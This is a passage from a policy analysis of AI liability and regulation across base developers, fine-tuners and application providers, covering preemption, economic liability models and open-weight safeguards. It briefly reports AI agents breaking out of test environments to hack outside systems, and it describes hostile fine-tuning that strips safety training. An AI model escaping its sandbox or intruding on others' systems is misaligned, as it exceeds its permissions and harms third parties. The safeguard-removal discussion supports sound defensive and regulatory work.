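Supporters of the federal bills mainly argue that developers should not set their own safety rules. Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

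The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes, on the ground that a single failure could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. However, the developer might not be able to pay for such a large loss either, which limits what liability can do.

Nvidia organised a letter in defence of open-weight models in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restricting them. Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed it. They argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, contribute to security, and let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. They asked policymakers to address real risks with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight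 Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after publication and that Anthropic did not. Masnick adds that restrictions would lead people to build on foreign models, because the leading Chinese ones tend to be open.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The letter is a good argument against a ban, but a duty to test a model before publishing it is not a ban, and could well be one of the targeted measures the signatories want. Some signatories also have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips these models run on and Microsoft rents out computing power. The supporters rely heavily on break-ins by agents that the developers themselves were running. Those incidents justify stricter control of a company's own tests, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer should be liable for what strangers do with its weights.

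The executive branch has so far favoured openness. Under the August 2026 White House guidelines, developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are expected to submit them for government testing before release. American open-weight models are exempt, as Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption spares smaller developers a delay, but for highly capable models, testing before release seems more important when the weights are open, because developers can correct only closed models afterwards.

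### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. By early December 2026 it had not passed a general law preempting state rules on AI, so California's statutes remained in effect.

President Trump had tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

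That month the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act, which would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this clause focused on laws that specifically regulate AI model development. SB 53 would have been an obvious target, while ordinary tort law and the rules on deepfake websites would probably have survived. In return, developers with revenues above $500 million would have faced federal audits and reporting duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that on 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the draft's core rules on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act.

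Federal preemption of state laws has opponents in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter". The organisations behind the ARI letter do not want Congress to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Senate's duty-of-care draft would override state laws, and a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would override them at least in part.

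Anthropic's draft shows what developers might gain from such a bargain. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Most harmful outputs would fall well below that threshold. Any federal bill would matter to their victims mainly for whether it leaves state tort law and laws such as AB 621 in place.

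### Cases A and B under the statutes

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, the Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime for the user to post the image if it looks authentic and either harms her or was meant to harm her. The social platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require the repository to remove the adapter, because a file of weights is not an image.

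If California law applies, her best new claim is against the inference host that runs the website. If she cannot find the website's operator, she can send evidence to the companies that supply its computing or process its payments, and sue any that still serve the website after 30 days. She may also have a claim against the fine-tuner if she can prove it knowingly helped. None of the statutes gives her a clear claim against a base developer that only published a general image model.

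The patient in case B gains much less. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and the AI Transparency Act does not require marks on text. AB 316 would stop the firm that sells the health chatbot from arguing that the chatbot chose the dose by itself, but the patient would still have to prove a defect or a lack of care. The RISE Act would not protect the developer here, because the patient used the chatbot without a professional. If a doctor had asked the same question and passed on the answer, the bill could protect a developer that met its conditions, and the patient would then have to seek compensation from the doctor.

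## How the placing of a duty changes safety spending

Which company must take precautions, and which must pay for harm, affects how much each spends on safety before anyone is hurt. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner began to analyse accident law in this way in the early 1970s, and economists have since expressed the analysis mathematically. They usually look for the rule that minimises the sum of what companies spend on precautions and the expected harm that remains. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

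In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100. Without care, its probability is 15 per cent, so the expected harm is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

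If only one company can prevent the accident, either form of liability can lead it to take moderate care. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so its cheapest choice is also the cheapest overall. Under fault liability, if courts regard moderate care as reasonable, the company can spend 3 on that care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15 for the harm.

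The two rules still differ in who bears the remaining expected harm of 10, which falls on the victim under fault liability. The product's price then leaves out this harm, so people use the product more than they would if they paid for all the damage it does.

### Two companies and one loss

In a layered product, several companies can reduce the same harm. Suppose that wrong doses from a health chatbot cause an expected harm of 10. The base developer could test the model's medical answers before release, which would cost 2 and remove 5 of the harm. The application provider could check every dose against a list of safe maximums, which would cost 1 and remove another 3. Both precautions are worth taking, because together they cost 3 and leave a harm of 2, for a total of 5 instead of 10.

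The law could make the base developer bear a fixed share *s* of every loss and the application provider the rest, whatever precautions they took. The base developer would save 5*s* by testing, so it would test only if 5*s* were more than 2, that is, if *s* were above 0.40. The application provider would save 3(1 − *s*) by checking doses, so it would check them only if *s* were below 0.67. Both companies would therefore take these precautions if *s* were between 0.40 and 0.67.

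This range can disappear. If the test costs 3.5 and the dose check 1.5, both are still worth doing, because they remove 5 and 3. But the base developer now tests only if its share is above 0.70, and the application provider checks doses only if the base developer's share is below 0.50, so no fixed split gives both companies a reason to act.

| Rule, at the higher costs | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions plus remaining harm |
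|---|---|---|
| Application provider bears every loss | Application provider | 1.5 + 7 = 8.5 |
| Base developer bears 60 per cent | Neither | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Base developer bears every loss | Base developer | 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 |
| A careless company pays the whole loss | Both | 5 + 2 = 7 |

The 60 per cent compromise is the worst rule in the table, because each company pays the full cost of its own precaution but saves only part of the loss it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes the general problem. Each company would have to bear the whole loss to take the best precautions, but under strict liability their shares add up to only one whole loss. Shavell's result is stricter than the example because his companies can adjust their care in small steps, so any company that bears less than the full loss spends somewhat too little.

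A fault rule can solve the problem, as William Landes and Richard Posner showed in 1980. If the application provider checks doses and the base developer skips its test, the base developer is the only careless company and expects to pay the remaining loss of 7, so it would rather spend 3.5 on the test. If the base developer tests and the application provider is careless, the application provider expects to pay 5, so it would rather spend 1.5 on checking doses. The two companies won't both stay careless either. If they shared the loss of 10 equally, each would expect to pay 5 and could avoid this by taking its own, cheaper precaution.

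Calabresi's best-known answer was to find the "least-cost avoider", the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) develops a similar test for strict liability. Shavell points out that the idea assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. In the example neither company's precaution is enough, and making either company bear everything costs 8.5, compared with 7 when both act. This is a reason to be wary of looking for a single responsible layer in an AI product.

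Under joint and several liability, the share a company expects to bear also depends on whether the other companies can pay, as in the earlier example of the insolvent fine-tuner.

Companies can sometimes solve the sharing problem by contract. Shavell notes that injurers who act together take the best precautions even under strict liability, because together they bear the whole loss. An application provider that bears the whole loss could pay the base developer 4 to run the test that costs 3.5. The payment would save the application provider 5, so both companies would gain. But they need a contract and a way to check that the developer ran the test, and a firm that just downloads public weights may have neither.

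### Who bears what is left

When both companies in the example have been careful, an expected harm of 2 remains, and the victims bear it under the fault rule. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) observe in *Sharing Residual Liability* that legal systems have traditionally put all such remaining loss on either the injurer or the victim.

A country can compensate victims and still give companies good incentives by imposing strict, joint and several liability towards the injured person, then making a careless company reimburse the careful ones. In the example, the only careless company would still pay 5 or 7, while two careful companies would share only the remaining 2. Both would therefore take their precautions, and the victim would be paid in either case. The EU and Brazil already have strict liability towards victims, so whether they get this benefit depends on how their courts divide the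 loss in claims for contribution. Fixed shares would bring back the original problem.

### What a court has to know

The fault rule works only if courts can recognise carelessness. American law has an economic test for this, the Hand formula, which *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) writes as *P* × *L* > *B*. A company is negligent if the probability of a loss (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*) exceeds the burden of preventing it (*B*). If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, the court should count only that part. In the example, the base developer is careless if it skips a test that costs 3.5 and prevents harm of 5.

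To apply the formula, a court needs to know what each precaution costs, how much harm it prevents and whether the company took it. The harm that one company's precaution prevents can depend on what the other company does. If the dose check catches most of the errors the test would find, the test may no longer be worth 3.5. Under strict liability, a court needs less information about precautions. It has to measure the harm, decide who caused it and, in product cases, decide whether there was a defect.

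Some precautions are also hard for a court to see. A court can find out whether a developer ran a particular test, but it can hardly judge how carefully the staff chose millions of training examples. Shavell explains that a fault rule gives companies no incentive to take precautions that courts cannot observe, while strict liability does, because those precautions still reduce the damages a company expects to pay. This is a good argument for strict liability for AI models, since much of the important work happens inside the developer's company.

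Mistakes by courts can raise or lower safety spending. A company that fears being unfairly found careless may spend too much to avoid that finding. If a court sets the standard far too high, a company may ignore it. For example, an application provider that expects to pay 5 for being careless will not spend 6 to meet the standard.

The sharing problem disappears if courts can trace each injury to one layer. Suppose faults in the base model cause 6 of the 10 units of expected harm and faults in the application cause the other 4. If each company pays for the injuries from its own faults, it gets the full benefit of its precautions. The base developer spends 3.5 to save 5, and the application provider spends 1.5 to save 3. Hacker and Holweg's suggestion that someone keep a copy of the original model for comparison would therefore improve incentives as well as help settle claims.

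Often the evidence will show only the probability that each company caused the harm. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, argues for making each party pay in proportion to that probability. The traditional rule, which makes a party liable only if the probability is above 50 per cent, can completely remove its incentive to spend on safety. For example, a fine-tuner that knows it causes 40 per cent of a certain kind of injury, and that nobody can trace the individual cases, would never have to pay. Proportional liability avoids this, but the court has to lower a company's share when the company makes its model safer, or the company gains too little from the improvement.

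Dari Mattiacci and Parisi conclude in *The Economics of Tort Law* that liability cannot give perfect incentives to everyone involved in an accident, and that lawmakers have to choose among imperfect rules. Regulatory duties avoid some of these difficulties, but a regulator still has to decide which layer of the supply chain must meet them.

### How a weak duty on one layer can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study safety spending as a game between a base developer and a fine-tuner that sells the finished product. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. Next, the base developer brings the model to a certain level of safety, and the fine-tuner raises it further. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

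In the simplest version of the game, customers pay only for safety, and the two companies receive these payoffs:

Base developer: *δrβ₁* − *c₀β₀*²

Fine-tuner: (1 − *δ*)*rβ₁* − *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, *δ* is the base developer's share of that revenue, and *c₀* and *c₁* measure how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.

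Let *c₀*, *c₁* and *r* all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally, so *δ* is 0.5. The game is easiest to solve from the last move backward. If the fine-tuner adds an amount *x* of safety, it earns 0.5*x* and spends *x*², so its profit is largest when *x* is 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the base developer has done. The base developer therefore faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving 0.1875.

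Now the regulator imposes a safety floor of 0.40 on the fine-tuner alone. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The base developer knows that the fine-tuner must reach 0.40 even without help, so it can spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. That half is 0.20, more than it earned before. The fine-tuner has to produce all the safety itself and keeps only 0.04, but this is still better than withdrawing.

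Without the floor, the base developer could not gain by doing this, because the fine-tuner would stop at 0.25 and the base developer's income would drop to 0.125. The duty on the fine-tuner guarantees the base developer that somebody else will do the work.

The formulas give these results for other floors, with the revenue still divided equally:

| Floor | Safety after the base developer's work | Final safety | Base developer's payoff | Fine-tuner's payoff |
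|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the base developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1.00 for the fine-tuner | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the base developer and 1.00 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor for each company doubles final safety and leaves both companies better off than they were without regulation. They could not achieve this by promising each other to do more. Once the base developer had reached 0.50, the fine-tuner would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, but only 0.25 by going on to 1.00 as promised. The base developer can foresee this, so it would not keep its promise either. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a "commitment device" and suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

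A strict floor for the fine-tuner alone also brings final safety to 1.00, but leaves the fine-tuner no profit. If its costs rose slightly, it would withdraw unless the base developer did more. The model therefore counts against strict duties on one layer, but less than it does against weak ones. A country that mainly regulates the service offered to the public, as China does, would have to set demanding standards to avoid the problem with weak duties.

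Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor lowers final safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets part of it. But the drop can be very small. In the numerical example in their proof, the companies choose their revenue split after learning that the floor is 0.49, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

The larger drop in the table depends on the equal split. If the companies could choose the split with the highest joint payoff after the regulator announced the floor of 0.40, they would give the base developer just under 40 per cent. With that share, the base developer does better by investing than by free-riding, so it invests again and final safety returns to 0.50. A serious loss of safety seems most likely where the companies cannot easily renegotiate, for instance when the base developer offers the same terms to everyone.

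In the full model, customers pay for performance as well as safety. In an illustration with three fine-tuners, a minimum safety level required only of the fine-tuners made two of the three products less safe, and adding a minimum for the base developer prevented this. In another set of simulations, when only the fine-tuner had to meet a minimum safety level, the base developer put all its money into performance and left safety to the fine-tuner.

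### Why the effect disappears in another model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a base developer that offers a hosted model to several competing firms. The hosted model lowers the firms' production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad advice, for which the firms pay fines or lose customers. Both the developer and the firms can prevent accidents by collecting more data for safety training. Tsoy finds that safety floors never lead either side to invest less in safety than it would without them, or at least never reduce the total investment.

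The order of events differs from the earlier game. The base developer invests first, and then the firms bargain with it over fees. Afterwards, the firms add their own safety data and compete for customers.

Each firm keeps adding data until another example costs more than it saves. Suppose that point comes at a total of 10 units of useful data. If the base developer's data is worth 4 units to the firm, the firm adds 6, and if it is worth only 1, the firm adds 9. A required minimum total of 8 changes nothing, while a minimum of 12 raises the total to 12. In Laufer and colleagues' unregulated game, by contrast, the fine-tuner adds 0.25 whatever the base developer does, so it does not make up for what the base developer leaves out.

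The base developer's incentive to spend on safety depends on when the companies bargain. In the earlier game, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so the base developer receives its share of the final revenue no matter who made the product safe. In Tsoy's model, the base developer negotiates after it has finished its AI model. If the AI model is less safe, the firms will have to spend more on their own data, so they will accept only a lower fee. A base developer that cuts its safety spending therefore loses part of its income, even if a regulator forces the firms to make up the shortfall in safety.

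Tsoy attributes the different results to the earlier paper's simplified costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. In the one-quality example, either a fine-tuner that fills the gap up to a fixed target or a fee negotiated after the base developer invests would probably prevent the backfiring. In practice, it therefore matters how base developers sell their models. Negotiating a new price for each version is closer to Tsoy's model, while a long-term agreement to share revenue is closer to the game above.

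Even without backfiring, the base developer may invest too little. Its safety data helps every firm, but the developer captures only part of the value in the negotiations. With subscription fees, this part equals its bargaining power, *φ*, a number between 0 and 1. As long as the firms also add data, the developer supplies only *φ* to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*) of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. Here *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, describes how well general safety data works for the firms' particular tasks. If *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, the developer supplies a quarter of that amount.

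The firms would be better off if they paid the base developer to do more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors also receive. Competition also leads them to spend more on their own safety data than would be best for the industry's profits. A minimum requirement for the base developer can correct some of this. The firms respond by cutting their own spending, so the product becomes safer only if the minimum exceeds the firms' target. Below that point, the benefit is that the base developer does work once that many firms would otherwise each have to do.

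Tsoy also considers making the base developer liable for part of the accident costs that the firms already bear. This changes neither investments nor profits, because the base developer adds the expected cost to its fees. The split of liability mattered a great deal in the chatbot example, but Tsoy's companies have a contract. In this version of the model, they negotiate the firm's safety investment together with the fee, so they can agree on the best precautions whoever is liable.

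Adding new liability instead of dividing existing liability has two opposite effects on safety spending. It encourages spending by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if additional safety data can prevent most of the accidents.

### Developers that earn nothing from later products

Both models link the base developer's safety spending to its income from the products that others build. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes two sources of this income for developers that keep their weights private. Firms pay one fee to fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, usually based on the amount of data, and another each time they use the model. A developer that publishes its weights and sells no related service receives neither fee.

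The formulas imply that a base developer with no revenue share or bargaining power has no financial reason to add safety. Neither paper states this, so it is an inference. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, a revenue share of zero reduces the base developer's payoff to −*c₀β₀*², so any spending on safety is a loss and its best choice is to spend nothing. In Tsoy's model, a base developer without bargaining power receives a fee that only covers the cost of running the model, so it adds nothing to the safety the model already has. The developer needs another reason to do more, such as a regulatory duty, the risk of liability or concern for its reputation.

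The finished product is not necessarily less safe as a result. In the example with equal costs, the fine-tuner would then keep all the revenue and bring the product to 0.50 alone, the same safety level as before. But the total cost would double from 0.125 to 0.25, because each further improvement in safety costs more and one company would be making all of them. If safety is cheaper for the base developer, the final level falls. For example, if the base developer's cost factor *c₀* is 0.5, final safety is 0.75 when the companies share the revenue equally and 0.50 when the base developer gets none.

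Tsoy's discussion of open weights is consistent with this account. A firm that uses an open-weight model starts from the model's basic level of safety and pays for all further data itself. The final level of safety is lower than with a hosted model only if the hosted model's developer would have provided more safety than the firms wanted to pay for on their own.

The inference applies only partly to a company like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models. It has a reason to make the model safe for its paying customers, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits from that work for free. It has much less reason to spend money on reducing risks that arise only after someone else has modified the model.

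A duty also affects a developer without revenue differently. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, such a developer would withdraw rather than meet any minimum safety requirement that costs money, unless it benefited from publishing the model in some other way.

### Misuse, outsiders and catastrophes

In both models, a fine-tuner can only keep or increase the safety it receives. In case A, however, the fine-tuner removes safeguards by training an image model to produce sexual pictures of real people. That fine-tuner and its customers want the harmful ability, so they will not make up for precautions the base developer failed to take, and they may undo the ones it took. A regulator therefore cannot rely on those who build on a base model to add missing safeguards when the misuse is deliberate.

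The models fit case B better, because the firm that sells the health chatbot loses money if it recommends dangerous doses. In these models, however, safety affects the companies' own revenue or costs. The woman in case A is not a customer of anyone in the chain, so her injury costs the companies nothing unless the law or bad publicity makes them pay. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for, although an appendix adds it. Including that harm does not always justify more safety spending, because safer AI models also cost less to use. Firms then produce more with them, which can lead to more accidents overall.

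Both papers assume that companies obey the floors. Tsoy assumes audits with fines large enough to ensure this, and in the earlier game a company cannot go below its floor. Real regulators have to find out how safe a model is, and a company may pass a test without making its product much safer. Neither paper tests its predictions with data on actual companies, so the numbers above illustrate how incentives work but cannot be used to predict how much any company would spend.

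Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as developers add training data. Laufer and colleagues represent all kinds of safety by a single number that customers reward a little more with each improvement. Neither approach suits a disaster that may happen once or never. Customers and firms cannot learn from experience how likely such a disaster is, so the risk may hardly affect prices or fees until the disaster occurs. The loss could then be far greater than the companies can pay. The case for testing the most dangerous models before release has to rest on other evidence.

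## What the base developer and the fine-tuner each control once weights are public

A fine-tuner can undo some of the base developer's safety work on an open-weight model, on purpose or by accident. How much of that work survives matters to legislators, because a duty to take precautions does little good if the first modification removes them.

Many people agree that responsibility for harm should, in fairness, follow control, but they disagree about who was in control when one party published the weights and another changed them.

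### Who was in control

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, draws on experience as the founder of Drupal, free software for running websites. If someone builds a fraudulent website with Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, not the Drupal project. But the project controls how it handles reports of security flaws, so it answers for that. By the same reasoning, a base developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release. Whoever builds the product answers for what it can access and do, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

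On this view the fine-tuner should answer for the change it made. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that liability rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because the fine-tuner alters what the model will do, how risky it is and which uses it suits. The proposed liability has five elements:

- Responsibility depends on the ability to control the model's capabilities.
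- The duty of care lasts through the whole process of fine-tuning.
- Separate liability rules cover the training data.
- An objective test decides whether an expansion of the model's capabilities was foreseeable, so a fine-tuner could not plead that it personally had not thought of it.
- Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

Under these rules, the medical fine-tuner in case B could not say it had only used someone else's model. Zhang thinks the EU has begun to move in this direction, while China's rules offer a basis for such liability but no specific way to assign it. The EU has not moved far, because its one-third computing test leaves out almost all fine-tuners.

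The argument for holding the base developer responsible starts with what it did before anyone fine-tuned the model. It chose the training data, decided what the model should be capable of, and published the weights, which nobody can recall. Some misuse is also easy to foresee. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A developer that publishes a similar model today therefore has good reason to expect misuse like that in case A. Buytaert, who favours open weights, concedes that for a model that made catastrophes much easier, the release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

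Much depends on whether fine-tuning adds an ability or uncovers one that was already there. Zhang's term suggests that it does more than uncover. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. If that is right, many abilities that seem to come from a fine-tuner come from the base developer. Large projects can be different, and the large gain that Cursor's training brought on its own programming test looks like more than a wrapper. A court would have to ask whether the fine-tuning before it had added an ability or uncovered one.

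Control alone is also too narrow a test, because a company can control a model without knowing what is wrong with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It also points out that companies tend not to share what they know about risks with the next company in the chain, probably for commercial reasons. A base developer that keeps quiet about a known weakness should then bear more responsibility for it, even if a fine-tuner was the last to change the weights.

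### Which safeguards survive

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove safeguards that its developer added by training. Researchers have tried to make this harder, and often report that their safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a slight adjustment to the weights after processing a small batch of examples. Methods that held out longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

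Keeping hazardous material out of the original training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms linked to biological threats. A gentler version of the filter used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about one document in twelve. The two-stage filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

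The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what models with safeguards added later withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards.

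The financial obstacle is still modest, since the hostile training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. It might deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group. The filtered models could also answer the biology questions when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer. Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information from a document or search engine that someone gives it.

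Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology, perhaps because half of the material was enough to learn from. A legal duty to "filter training data" would mean little unless the law specified how thoroughly.

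Two studies from autumn 2026 are more encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of a subject during the original training, using medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested specialised biology models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Withholding viral proteins made these models worse at modelling such proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. All the models in both studies are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, so it remains uncertain how well the results carry over.

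The choice of medical text in *DETER* also shows a drawback, since an honest medical fine-tuner, like the one in case B, would find such a model much harder to adapt. No sensible developer would suppress all of medicine, but the same problem arises wherever dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, as in computer security. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such knowledge is hard to filter well, but still judges filtering the safer option while safeguards added later remain so weak.

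Filtering doesn't suit every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering builds durable safeguards when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they remove toxic language or a very narrow topic. Making a sexual image requires no specialised body of knowledge like virology. The experiments therefore give little reason to think filtering would have stopped the fine-tuner in case A, who could supply the missing pictures. Filtering might still make the unmodified model safer. In case B the model has learned something wrong, so the developer needs accurate medical data rather than less medical data.

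### Testing a worst-case version before release

Since a developer cannot rely on its safeguards after release, it can try to find out beforehand what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, then trained versions of the model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking.

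The modified versions did worse overall on OpenAI's own tests than o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them, which contributed to its decision to publish.

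The AI company Thinking Machines ran a similar but apparently less demanding test before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training variants to comply with harmful requests, but mentions no attempt to teach them further dangerous skills. The variants were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company states that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

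Both companies compared their models largely with what people could already download. That is a reasonable way to measure how much one release adds, but every developer can justify its release by comparing it with the one before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable, and recommends stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

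Such tests were rare until recently. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six models' documentation mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only gpt-oss's described a test of a maliciously modified version. Among image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, the documentation for two mentioned selecting data for safety, and none described such a test. A developer may have taken precautions without reporting them, but an application provider choosing a model would have no way of knowing. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open weights, which fits the economic argument about developers who earn nothing from later products.

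Some companies are changing their practice. The Chinese developer Z.AI reported none of these precautions for GLM-4.5 in 2025. For GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it let selected security partners test the model first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, although some of them work for Z.AI. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends giving auditors full access to a model, because testing only its inputs and outputs cannot show what a modified version could do.

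### What harmless-looking fine-tuning can break

A fine-tuner can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic content would not flag these examples. The paper therefore proposes scoring each example by its effect on the model's safety rather than its content.

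The medical fine-tuner in case B should check that every training answer is correct and also repeat the base model's general safety tests on the finished model, including tests unrelated to medicine. Fine-tuning might have made the chatbot more willing to encourage self-harm even if it gives correct doses. The training run is far below any computing threshold in the EU or the United States, so at present only fear of liability or the fine-tuner's own conscience is likely to prompt these tests.

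If the tests reveal a problem, more training may not fully fix it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model, trained on narrow data, that was shown a picture and described a skydiving scene that wasn't there. An AI judge scored the answer 95 for "misalignment". After further training on harmless data, the model's answer was judgmental and stereotyped but scored only 55. One answer is weak evidence, and inventing a skydiving scene seems more like an error than a sign of bad intent. Still, a fine-tuner that repairs a model would be wise to rerun all the tests. It could also start over from the original weights, which is easy when they are public.

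### Tracing an output to a layer

After a harm, investigators can test the original model and the modified one with the same prompt, as Hacker and Holweg suggest. This is easier with open weights because anyone can keep a copy of the original, whereas the developer of a closed model may withdraw the old version.

Suppose that investigators in case B ask the patient's question 100 times in each of four set-ups. They have to repeat it because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. These invented figures show how many answers contain a dangerous dose:

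| Model | Without the firm's instructions | With the firm's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3 |
| Medically fine-tuned model | 4 | 30 |

The danger comes from combining the fine-tuning with the instructions, since neither does much damage alone. If the fine-tuned model had given 30 dangerous answers in both columns, the medical training would be the obvious cause. The comparison shows which test would have caught the problem, but not how to divide the blame between the two companies. Only the firm that sells the chatbot had both the fine-tuned model and its own instructions, so it was best placed to test them together.

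The comparison also requires the exact versions, settings and earlier conversation, as well as the compressed copy if the inference host ran one. Even a perfect comparison identifies only the change that led to the output. In case A that change would always be the adapter, and a court would still have to decide whether the base developer should have made the adapter harder to create.

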